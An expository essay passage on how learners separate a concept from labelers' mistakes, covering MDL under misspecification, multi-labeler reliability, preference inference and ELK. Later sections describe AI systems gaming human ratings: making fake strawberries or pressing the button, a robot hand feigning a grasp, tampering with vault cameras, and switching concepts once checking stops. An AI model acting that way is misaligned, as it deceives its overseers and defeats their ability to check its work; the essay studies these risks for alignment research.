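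The general result uses the entropy function H(μ) = −μ lg μ − (1 − μ) lg(1 − μ), which is roughly the number of bits per label needed to list exceptions that occur at rate μ. If the best hypothesis disagrees with a share μ of the labels, MDL can keep choosing hypotheses whose share of disagreement is anywhere between μ and H(μ)/2. The gap between μ and this limit is widest at μ = 0.2, where the limit is about 36 percent. Bayesian methods that assume a single error rate can fail in the same way.

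The construction is artificial because it needs an unlimited supply of rivals and a code that can identify the *k*th rival in little more than lg *k* bits. The customs official with a million rules is safe, because chance matches among so few rules would run out after about 20 hard cases. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their proof covers classifiers that give only yes-or-no answers, while Bayesian statisticians mostly use ones that give numbers. Still, Grünwald and Roos list the problem in their overview of MDL as a known weakness when every available model is wrong but some are useful.

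One repair replaces the total number of bits with a different score. If *c* is a hypothesis that takes b bits to state and *m* is the number of labels, the learner minimizes

share of labels that *c* gets wrong + √((b ln 2 + ln *m*) / 2*m*).

This comes from the Occam's Razor bound. With 1,000 labels, the lucky rival scores about 0.46, even though it gets none of them wrong. The intended concept scores about 0.28 if it takes 10 bits to state. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner using this score eventually predicts new labels about as well as the best available hypothesis, whatever code it uses. But the repair only ensures good prediction of labels. If a labeler is usually wrong on some describable class of cases, the best predictor of her labels includes those mistakes, so a learner using the new score would also eventually count distant raccoons as cats.

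Another repair, which Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi each proposed, is to change the balance between the two parts of the code, for example by putting a fixed weight on the hypothesis. With the numbers above, any weight above about 1.2 restores the intended concept. But no fixed weight works for every labeler. With a weight of 2, the rule can still select a rival that disagrees with 2 percent of the labels over a concept that disagrees with 1 percent. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) calculate the worst long-run error for every weight and noise level, using a slightly modified version of the rule. They take Grünwald and Langford's result to suggest that the standard weight of 1 gives simplicity too little influence.

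The learner could also allow a separate error rate for each kind of case, as statisticians do when they give each branch of a decision tree its own rate. This fixes the false assumption but makes the set of possible models much larger. If the rates may exceed one half, the radiologist's exception list is equally long whether her concept includes faint cases or not, because picking out 60 faint cases in 100 takes as many bits as picking out the other 40. The learner then chooses the simpler concept, however long the record is. If that is the concept without an exception for faint cases, the choice is right in World A and wrong in World B.

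Grünwald and Langford also reject the idea of letting the learner combine hypotheses into weighted mixtures. General theorems then guarantee that Bayesian learning converges, but possibly on a mixture that classifies cases less accurately than the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford are more open to the idea that a sensible choice of code would avoid the problem, since their proof applies only to some codes. MDL finds the right hypothesis under almost any code if the assumption about errors is correct, but if the assumption is false, the choice of code can matter even with infinite data.

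### Several labelers and no answer key

If several people label the same cases, a learner can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any of the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, illustrating it with anesthetists who had judged the same patients' fitness for anesthesia. The learner starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's, and estimates each labeler's error rates by comparing her labels with these answers. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the labelers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

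A simple example with three labelers shows why this can work. Suppose Dora, Erik and Fay are wrong 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two labelers agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong, so Dora and Erik agree on 74 percent of cases, Dora and Fay on 66 percent, and Erik and Fay on 62 percent. The learner has only these three agreement rates to work from.

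Let *a* = 1 − 2*e* for a labeler with error rate *e*, so that *a* is 1 if she is never wrong and 0 if she guesses. For any two labelers, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their *a*'s. The three products here are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Dora and dividing by the third gives

*a*² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so Dora's *a* is 0.8 and her error rate is 10 percent. The same calculation gives the correct rates for Erik and Fay.

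For this, the learner doesn't have to assume that the concept is simple, or even look at the cases. But two labelers aren't enough. With only Dora and Erik, their 74 percent agreement could also mean that Dora is never wrong and Erik is wrong 26 percent of the time. The learner also has to assume that the labelers are mostly right, because *a* = −0.8 solves the equation too.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows more than two possible answers, and a labeler's error rates may depend on which answer is correct. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem about three-way tables, which implies that three independent labelers are usually enough here as well, except that the labels alone don't show which answer is which. Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes extended this result to a wide range of statistical models in 2009. In 2023 Yang Liu, Hao Cheng and Kun Zhang used Kruskal's theorem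 to show that identifying error rates that vary from case to case generally takes several labels for each case.

All of these results require the labelers to err independently. Suppose instead that Erik and Fay had the same teacher and make the same mistakes, on 20 percent of cases, while Dora is still wrong independently on 10 percent. Erik and Fay always agree, and each agrees with Dora on 74 percent of cases. The calculation now gives Erik and Fay an error rate of zero and Dora, who is the most accurate, an error rate of 26 percent. If half of the cases are positive, these false error rates fit the labels perfectly.

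Adding Hugo, another independent labeler, would show that something is wrong. If Erik and Fay were always right and Hugo's and Dora's mistakes were independent, Hugo and Dora would agree less often than they do. But either Erik and Fay or Dora and Hugo could be sharing their mistakes. With a fifth independent labeler, simplicity helps. Either Erik and Fay share their mistakes, or they are always right and the other three share theirs. The first explanation is simpler, because only one pair shares mistakes, and it is also true. This depends on the teacher having had few pupils. If three of the five labelers were his pupils, the simpler explanation would be that the pupils are right and the other two share their mistakes.

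People can also make the same mistakes because they find the same cases hard. Suppose three labelers are always right on half the cases, and each is independently wrong on 40 percent of the other half. Each has an overall error rate of 20 percent. Any two of them agree on 76 percent of cases, so the calculation puts their error rates at only about 14 percent.

More labelers would still help with these hard cases, because each labeler is right more than half the time. If 25 people independently label a case and each has a 40 percent chance of error, the majority will be wrong about 15 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 85 percent of the time, and adding people raises that rate. Diochnos notes that labels from crowdsourcing and automated systems may be systematically biased as well as noisy, so collecting more of them may not bring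 the learner closer to the truth.

For the radiologist's faint cases, a different kind of source would be more useful, such as a CT scan, which can show signs of pneumonia that an ordinary X-ray misses. CT scans can be wrong too, but they are much less likely to be wrong about the same patients for the same reason. They could also help distinguish the two worlds, as a closer look does with the raccoon. If a scan shows early pneumonia in a patient the radiologist had cleared, she may take back her label, or she may say that she wouldn't call anything so slight "pneumonia".

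## The chooser whose preferences must be told apart from her mistakes

Choices raise the same problem as the radiologist's labels, because people sometimes choose things they don't want. Suppose Ines plays chess well, except that she overlooks *forks*, moves that attack two pieces at once, when the attacker is a knight jumping backward. She allowed such a fork in 20 of her last 1,000 moves and lost a rook each time. Nearly everyone would say she wanted to keep her rooks, but an observer who has only her moves needs a reason to say so.

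Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favoring simple explanations doesn't provide a way to tell a chooser's preferences from her mistakes.

### Wants and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behavior with a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy if p(R) = π. The intended pair for Ines is a planner that searches well but omits backward knight moves, and a reward function that represents her wish to win.

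They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, so watching more games wouldn't help. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier called this the "easy goal inference problem". The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable account of what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this easy version is far from solved. An AI that only imitates Ines can copy the table. To play better on her behalf, it has to drop some of her habits, and predicting her moves more accurately doesn't show which ones.

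Their first theorem is that every reward function R fits every policy π. A planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π for every R.

This matters to anyone acting for her. Suppose an AI chooses moves for Ines and can't tell whether she wants to win or to lose. Its shortfall is the distance from the outcome it gets to the best possible one if she wants to win, and to the worst if she wants to lose. These two distances add up to the whole range from best to worst, so at least one of them is half that range or more, whatever the AI plays. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

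### Five explanations of the same moves

One rival explanation is that Ines enjoys losing rooks to retreating knights. Her moves count against it, because someone who enjoyed this would set up such forks when she could, and Ines doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann construct their rival explanations from her policy, which makes those explanations harder to dismiss.

| Pair | What Ines wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
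|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | to win | searches well, but ignores backward knight moves | the 20 moves that allowed forks |
| Greedy | to play exactly the moves she plays | perfectly | none |
| Anti-greedy | to avoid exactly those moves | as badly as possible | all 1,000 moves |
| Indifferent | nothing | plays those moves whatever she wants | none |
| Reversed | to lose | plays as if she wanted the opposite, with the same blind spot | most of the other 980 moves |

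The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function paired with it gives 1 to the action π picks and 0 to every other action, so the planner always reproduces π. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before using it, so the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R). The reversed pair negates both parts of the intended pair in the same way. They call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs *degenerate*.

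None of these pairs is much longer than the simplest compatible pair. The shortest program that states a compatible pair becomes a program for her policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. We get the indifferent pair by adding "output this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. We get the greedy pair by adding the reward "1 for the move this program picks, 0 for any other" and the planner "take the move with the highest reward". The anti-greedy pair also needs the two minus signs.

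These additions are the same however complicated the person's behavior is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if such conversions never add more than *c* bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, and the reversed pair's length is within *c* bits of the intended pair's.

### Whether the intended pair is the shortest

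A pair within *c* bits of the simplest may still be longer than it. Suppose the intended pair for Ines takes 5,000 bits: 100 for what counts as winning, 4,840 for her way of searching and 60 for the blind spot. Suppose also that no shorter program reproduces her moves. The rivals then have to contain the intended pair, or something just as long. If each needs another 20 to 40 bits, simplicity selects the right explanation by that small margin.

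Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for real people the intended pair isn't close to the minimum, and point out that it has to include a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to include how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple method for inferring what people want from their behavior.

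These arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but they need to show that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the behavior. A person's behavior may be complicated because her wants and biases are. If so, the intended pair could be the shortest description, and the theorems don't rule this out.

The conjecture would hold, though, for someone like Jonas, a beginner who wants to win but plays by three rules of thumb. He gives check if he can, otherwise takes an undefended piece if there is one, and otherwise pushes a pawn. Suppose a full statement of his rules takes 500 bits. The indifferent pair, in which he wants nothing, needs perhaps 20 more. The intended pair has to specify what winning is, which takes 100 bits, and also how his play would change if he wanted something else, because a planner has to give a policy for every reward function. The explanation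 that includes the ordinary aim is therefore longer, as it was for the adder who never carries, and simplicity will favor the indifferent pair however many games Jonas plays.

### How much the constant and the language matter

If shorter hypotheses are more probable in the way Quinlan and Rivest describe, a lead of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one, so it matters a good deal how large *c* is and which pair is ahead. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer objected that a similar constant in the submitted version could be large, and that a vast number of pairs could then count as among the simplest. The reviewer asked for an upper bound but expected the central claim to hold. The final version gives no figure and calls a language reasonable if *c* seems intuitively low enough.

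For the reversed pair, the lead may reflect little more than a convention. Engineers often write programs that minimize a penalty instead of maximizing a reward. In a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest number, the shortest program for Ines's moves would give low numbers to winning positions. We could read those numbers as measuring what she wants, in which case she wants to lose and plans perversely, or as measuring what she wants to avoid, in which case she wants to win. The program is the same either way, so we have to decide what its numbers stand for.

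Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some languages. Someone could design a language that uses the single symbol "0" for the intended pair and an extremely long string for every other pair. Enough data can usually make up for an awkward language when hypotheses make different predictions. Here both pairs predict every move, so no amount of data changes the difference in their lengths or reduces the influence of the language.

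They also consider measures that count running time as well as length. The indifferent pair does just as well on these, because it runs her policy and ignores the reward. The greedy planner would be slower if it had to check every possible move against her policy, but if it can read the program that computes the reward, it can find the policy inside and run that once. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

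### One total for two parts

Labels have the same structure as moves. A full explanation of someone's labels includes her concept, the way she gets from the concept to a label, and a list of any labels the first two don't explain. Description length is the total number of bits for all three, so it couldn't be used to tell whether the clause about distant raccoons belonged to the labeler's concept or to her eyesight.

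Labels also have degenerate explanations. The labeler's concept of "cat" may cover exactly the things she calls "cat", so that she is never wrong, or exactly the things she refuses to call "cat", so that she is always wrong. Or she may have no concept, only a habit of producing the word. Each of these explains the whole record well, so a rule that scores explanations of the whole record can't be relied on to separate the concept from the labeler's mistakes correctly.

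In most sciences this would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. Physicists could use either, so which is more probable makes no practical difference. But someone who wants to help Ines needs to know what she wants, not just what she will do next. He should warn her about the knight if she wants to win and keep quiet if she wants to lose.

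### Learning biases where the goal is known

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which concern what people want or how rational they are and can't come from observation alone. They think people often agree about one another's mistakes because they share such assumptions.

The most common assumption is that people choose roughly what is best for them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that rely on it, one in economics and one in machine learning. Even under this assumption, many reward functions can fit the same choices, but it can be very useful. One project inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The economists' models explain seemingly random choices by supposing that people respond to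 things the observer can't see. An economist using such a model would look for a hidden reason behind Ines's lost rooks and would never conclude that she had made a mistake.

We know more in chess, where the rules define winning and a tournament player presumably wants to win. We can therefore learn what mistakes she tends to make and look for the same bias where we don't know her goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some agents were shortsighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the agents planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Planning with the inferred rewards earned on average 89.5 percent of the available reward,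 compared with 67 percent when the inference assumed that the agents were perfectly rational and 80 percent when it assumed that they were rational with some random noise.

Shah and colleagues also fitted the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. One version started from a planner trained to be rational. Another started from scratch, with only a mild penalty that favored simpler planners. For the perfectly rational agent, the version that started from scratch correctly predicted 72 percent of moves on grids with new walls, against 64 percent for the other version. But planning with its inferred rewards earned only about 3 percent of the available reward, compared with 88.5 percent for the other version. This is the clearest evidence that a better fit to behavior can come with a worse estimate of the agent's rewards, though the agents were artificial and the penalty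 was only a crude version of MDL.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to go directly from behavior to rewards, using examples where both are known. The network scored close to the maximum on the same grids. In other tests, a simulated robot arm reached for a target, and some demonstrations aimed consistently at the wrong place, even at the mirror image of the target. The network inferred rewards well from these demonstrations, and better than from very noisy ones. Random mistakes were easier to handle in labels with no answer key, but once a learner has examples with known answers, a consistent mistake can be easier to correct because the learner can work backward from it.

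The method works only if the person behaves the same way where her goal is known and where it isn't. This is plausible for two games of chess, but we can infer little about how Ines might misjudge a job offer from her tendency to overlook retreating knights. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases across tasks.

A weaker assumption is that someone's choices fall short of the best by no more than some limit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit for each of several people who share a goal, and keep every reward function on which each person's behavior stays within her limit. With enough varied behavior, the remaining set can come close to the one a perfect performer would give, even if nobody is nearly perfect. If Ines may fall only slightly short of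 the best play, the limit rules out that she wants to lose. It doesn't rule out a reward function that values everything equally, because all behavior is perfect by that standard, so Kim and colleagues need further steps to deal with it. If the declared limit is too strict, the method may throw out the true reward function.

### Warnings, regrets and the inside of the chooser

More observations of the same kind can't replace such assumptions, just as more labels couldn't distinguish the radiologist's two worlds. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models (2026)* proves a similar result about finding the action someone prefers, and notes that reliable statements of preference, justified restrictions on what is possible, or experiments can distinguish such worlds.

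Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show when experiments help. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, but the user fails to notice half of the successes. She will choose as an accurate user would if the options succeeded 40 and 20 percent of the time. From the choices alone, no method can tell these two users apart better than chance.

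The observer could instead make the chosen option fail many times in a row. An accurate user will give it up, but a user with a strong enough *confirmation bias*, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, will keep choosing it if she was confident to begin with. The observer can't use this test to detect the user who misses half of the successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone. An experiment therefore has to suit the bias it is meant to detect.

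Pointing out the knight to Ines before she moves can't by itself show whether she had overlooked the fork. If she then saved her rook every time, we would conclude that she had, but her policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, already includes what she does after a warning. The greedy pair fits that behavior too, with a reward for saving the rook when someone has warned her and for losing it when nobody has. To reject the greedy pair, we have to give more weight to what she does after the warning, as with Clara's corrected answers, and her moves alone can't justify the extra weight.

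We could also ask her. If she says "I didn't see the knight", then under the greedy pair, saying so is just one more thing she wanted to do. *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate, and extends it to other things they say. But people also express regret to be polite or to excuse themselves, so a usable version of the assumption has to specify when they mean it.

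People may also be wrong about their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance (2026)*, users ranked urgency as the most important influence on when they wanted help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a message required correlated most strongly with their choices, at about 0.6. The title implies that the choices show what users preferred, but users could equally have cared about urgency and neglected it when choosing. The mismatch alone doesn't show which is right.

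People's statements are still informative about some things. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* found that people's requests about the length of AI answers tracked how much weight they gave to length when judging the answers. But people's broader priorities had almost no relation, on average, to measures computed from the text of the answers. It seems safer to rely on someone's statement about a particular feature or move than on her general account of what matters to her.

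Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the chooser's internal calculations as well as her choices. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet, and either of two calculations could have led her to do so. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is high. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates that chance from his confident betting and calls because it is low.

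Someone who could read Alice's program might therefore learn what she wants, provided names in it such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no such names, so an observer would first have to find out which of its processes estimate the cards and which represent what the person wants.

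## An AI that learns what people will say instead of what is true

To find out what Alice wants, an observer has to learn how she thinks. An AI that learns from people's labels may also learn how those people think, even if nobody intends it to, because the labels depend on what the labelers notice and believe. The clause about distant raccoons described only one habit of one labeler. A capable AI could model her eyesight, attention and beliefs about animals, and use that model to predict what she will say.

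An AI trained on human labels could learn to predict what people will say instead of what is true. Two thought experiments show how this could happen. In the first, some labels are wrong, so a model of the labeler fits them better than the intended concept does, though a penalty on complexity may prevent the AI from learning that model. In the second, all the labels are correct, but the penalty itself may lead the AI to learn the model of the labeler.

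### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the example with mistaken labels in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. Some people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, so they must first teach it what a strawberry is. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later the AI will produce its own objects, which should be real strawberries.

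Before the button goes down, a farm grows the strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and moves her hand. The AI is meant to learn about the strawberry, near the start of this chain, but its labels come from the button at the end. The button is the finger in the title, pointing at the strawberry.

If there were never any mistakes or accidents, the AI could explain the labels equally well by whether the object is a strawberry, whether the second person judges it to be one, or whatever causes the button to be pressed. But suppose the first person puts out a plastic strawberry, and the second is fooled and presses the button. A hypothesis about strawberries gets this label wrong, while one about her judgments gets it right. Another time, there is a scarf on the pedestal, and she slips on a banana peel and hits the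 button by accident. She never thought the scarf was a strawberry, so even a perfect model of her judgments gets this label wrong, and the AI would have to know about the peel to predict it.

Later links in the chain predict the labels better because they reflect the influence of the earlier ones. Strawberries cause presses, so a hypothesis about presses already accounts for strawberries, and it also accounts for what happens between the pedestal and the button, which a hypothesis about strawberries leaves out.

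An AI that had learned one of the later links in the chain might make a plastic strawberry, or a small robot that presses the button. Adding a third person who can override the button when she spots a fake only makes the chain longer, since the AI could fool her too.

We could test whether the labeler's "cat" covered raccoons by showing her one up close. An AI can't rely on such experiments if it judges the result by the button. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic ones count, a good enough fake will get a yes even if people didn't mean to include them. Arbital suggests that the AI could instead describe the candidate concepts in words and ask which one people meant. It could also act conservatively by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket as the people who trained it.

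### What a model of the labeler costs

This argument is only about accuracy, while MDL also counts the bits needed to state the hypothesis. In a record of 1,000 labels, listing the press caused by the banana peel as an exception takes 10 bits. Adding a clause about banana peels to the hypothesis would probably take more, so the press stays on the exception list, like Anna's addition mistakes.

Suppose one object in a hundred is a plastic strawberry that fools the labeler. An AI can fit the labels by learning what a strawberry is and listing the labeler's mistakes, or by predicting what the labeler will say. If the AI had to describe human eyesight from scratch in, say, 10,000 bits, the list of mistakes would be shorter than that description until there were about 124,000 labels. But an AI that already models people for other purposes only has to refer to that model. If the reference takes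 30 bits, the list is longer than the reference by the 500th label.

So a penalty on complexity protects the intended concept best when the AI knows little about people. A related worry, raised on Arbital, is that an AI may understand strawberries long before it understands psychology. It could then learn the right concept during development and switch to the wrong one later, after everyone has stopped checking.

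Even if the AI is forbidden to explain the labels by modeling the labeler, it may still model her indirectly, through a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal. A long enough list of the shapes, colors and textures that make something a "strawberry" could amount to a description of what fools her. Capping the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned it well might prevent this. Yudkowsky thinks the problem may be manageable in machine learning, but he expects it to return in an AI advanced enough to find ways around the restriction.

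### Mistakes with short descriptions

Yudkowsky later made the general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that people who rate an AI's outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable" errors, so the explanation that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized whatever earns high ratings would kill the people who give them.

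There is good evidence that raters' mistakes follow patterns. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings and use its predictions to train another AI. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length and to whether it agrees with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. A major reason is that raters lack knowledge or time, or have biases. A preference for longer answers takes very few words to describe. In a well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgments of video clips moved between the camera and a ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball.

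It is less clear that such mistakes are deadly. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that a model that was slightly off everywhere would be fine, but that in some situations ratings are far from what people want, and an AI that pursues high ratings will look for those situations. As a mild example, he describes someone who spends 95 percent of a day at a theme park standing in line. The lines may make up only 30 percent of that person's memory of the day, so a rating given afterwards misses much of what happened.

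Tyre also doubts that training would lead an AI to pursue ratings. Early in training it won't have a detailed model of the raters, so it may first learn simpler lessons, such as that hurting people is bad. It would have to generalize from stabbing and shooting to any bodily harm, but stop before "whatever the raters mark down". Tyre admits that this requires generalization to stop at a convenient point. Wentworth thinks it won't stop there, because an AI that pursues ratings earns more reward in every training case where ratings and people's real interests differ.

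He distinguishes between having a concept and acting on it. An AI might well form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labels, because the concept is useful for predicting people. But it could still plan to get high ratings instead of acting on that concept.

Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's claim is conditional. It describes what would happen if an AI pursued ratings as hard as it could, and leaves open whether training on labeled examples of happy and unhappy people would produce such an AI. This reading seems right. Regular mistakes give a learner some reason to model the labeler, but the strength of that reason depends on how many mistakes are in the record and how simply the learner can describe them.

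### The diamond in the vault

Careful labeling might prevent regular mistakes, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes a case where even perfect labels may not be enough. The problem is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that people don't know how to operate. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI chooses plans whose footage they like. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without internally representing the replacement or the tampering.

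Christiano and his co-authors therefore want to train a second model, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People provide the training labels by answering such questions about cases they fully understand. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases people don't understand.

To make this precise, the report assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables connected by probabilities. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. Two kinds of reporter would then give the right answers in training:

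- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points where the predictor represents a diamond, checks whether they are inside the vault, and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What people can tell | Direct translator | Human simulator |
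|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | it is there | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | it is gone | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it behind an obvious screen | it is gone | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | nothing looks wrong | "no" | "yes" |

People can supply reliable labels only for the first three rows, where the two reporters agree. Both reporters fit those labels without exceptions, so more labels of this kind can't distinguish them, just as more of the radiologist's labels couldn't distinguish her two worlds. If people make a mistake that the simulator can copy, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside because they ask which reporter training would find when both fit equally well.

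*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the "human simulator" is one of many possible reporters that work out answers from the footage themselves instead of looking them up in the predictor. Such a reporter may have no tendency to deceive anyone, although the name can suggest a model that tries to please people. It fails on hard questions because it learned to reason only from questions that people could answer. If that is right, a training method that ruled out every explicit model of a person could still produce a reporter that missed the theft.

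### Why the simulator may be shorter

At first sight, a penalty on complexity should favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the translator only has to map between two sets of concepts.

But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose we want to know how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the dictionary is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the dictionary needs longer and longer instructions for finding a person among them. The simulator stays the same size because it uses only the predicted footage and interprets it as a human would.

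Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. MDL selects the translator if the predictor's concepts resemble ours and the dictionary takes 100,000 bits, but selects the simulator if they don't and the dictionary takes five million. In the raccoon case, MDL selected the wrong hypothesis only after a long record. Here it may select the simulator from the first label, even though every label is correct, just as it favored addition without carrying from the first label in Clara's case.

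Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine inhabitants who can't see single cells, only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The inhabitants think in terms of objects, such as one type that moves diagonally and another that moves back and forth, while the predictor works with cells. To answer questions about objects, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each type, but the simulator needs only the inhabitants' rules for how objects behave.

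The description "moves diagonally at speed one" is the same length no matter how many cells the object has. But specifying a pattern can take up to 100 bits if it fills a square of 10 by 10 cells, and up to a million if it fills one of 1,000 by 1,000. With large enough objects, the translator is the longer program. The rules of the Game of Life fit on a few lines, so a short predictor doesn't guarantee a short translator.

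Training a separate reporter for each kind of question would make the translator shorter, because it would have to translate only a few human concepts. The simulator would still need a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one kind of question well. But the translator would still grow with the predictor, so with a large enough predictor it could again be longer than the simulator.

None of this shows that training would usually produce a simulator. The report uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and his co-authors chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on today's AI could fail suddenly on a more capable one.

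### Better labels

The builder can try to find labels that the simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, tamper with the camera, and then label the case correctly because she knows what she did. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. She thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. Someone watching thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this label wrong.

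The breaker replies with a better simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses as an extremely patient person would. It gets right every label that the translator gets right, but it would still miss an attack that depended on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

People could also learn more about the world with the help of AI assistants, and then label harder cases. But training a predictor may take far fewer resources than gaining knowledge by doing science. For example, an AI that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than one that only predicts its shape. When resources are limited, the predictor may therefore represent things that the assistants can't yet explain.

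In a more speculative proposal, people would adopt whatever Bayes net best predicts the footage. But the best net may have no variable for diamonds or thieves, so people would again need a translator to learn what it implies about the diamond.

Ordinary mistakes would matter less if a training method already favored the translator. If the method made the translator 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, the translator could list 65 mistakes in a record of a million labels, which takes about 994 bits, and still be the shorter explanation. But if the simulator can predict the mistakes, it needs no such list, while the translator's list grows with the record. At a rate of one mistake in 100,000 labels, the list outgrows the 1,000-bit advantage before the six millionth label.

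Christiano and colleagues think this problem is easier than the other. People could penalize an answer only when they are sure another is better, and an AI critic could point out where they might be wrong. They could also find and recheck the few labels that most affect how the reporter answers in confusing cases. With a billion labels, the error rate might have to be below one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think is achievable with enough care.

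### Penalties on computing time and late evidence

The translator may be faster than the simulator, even if it is longer. It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the footage to the conclusion a human would reach to answer even one question.

This advantage may disappear if the predictor is very large. In a net with ten trillion variables, just looking up the relevant ones could take longer than imitating a person. The translator needs training cases where human reasoning from the footage takes a lot of computation that the translator can avoid. Some difficult cases won't help, because both reporters may fail if the answer depends on decoding an encrypted message. The authors still find this approach more promising than a penalty on length, because they can't rule out a set of training cases that would make it work.

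One could also penalize a reporter according to how much computation the predictor needed to produce the results the reporter reads. This would count against reporters that depend on what people will see, because the predictor works out the footage last. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake picture of the room, and the picture later tears in view of the camera. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor represents it, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will tear.

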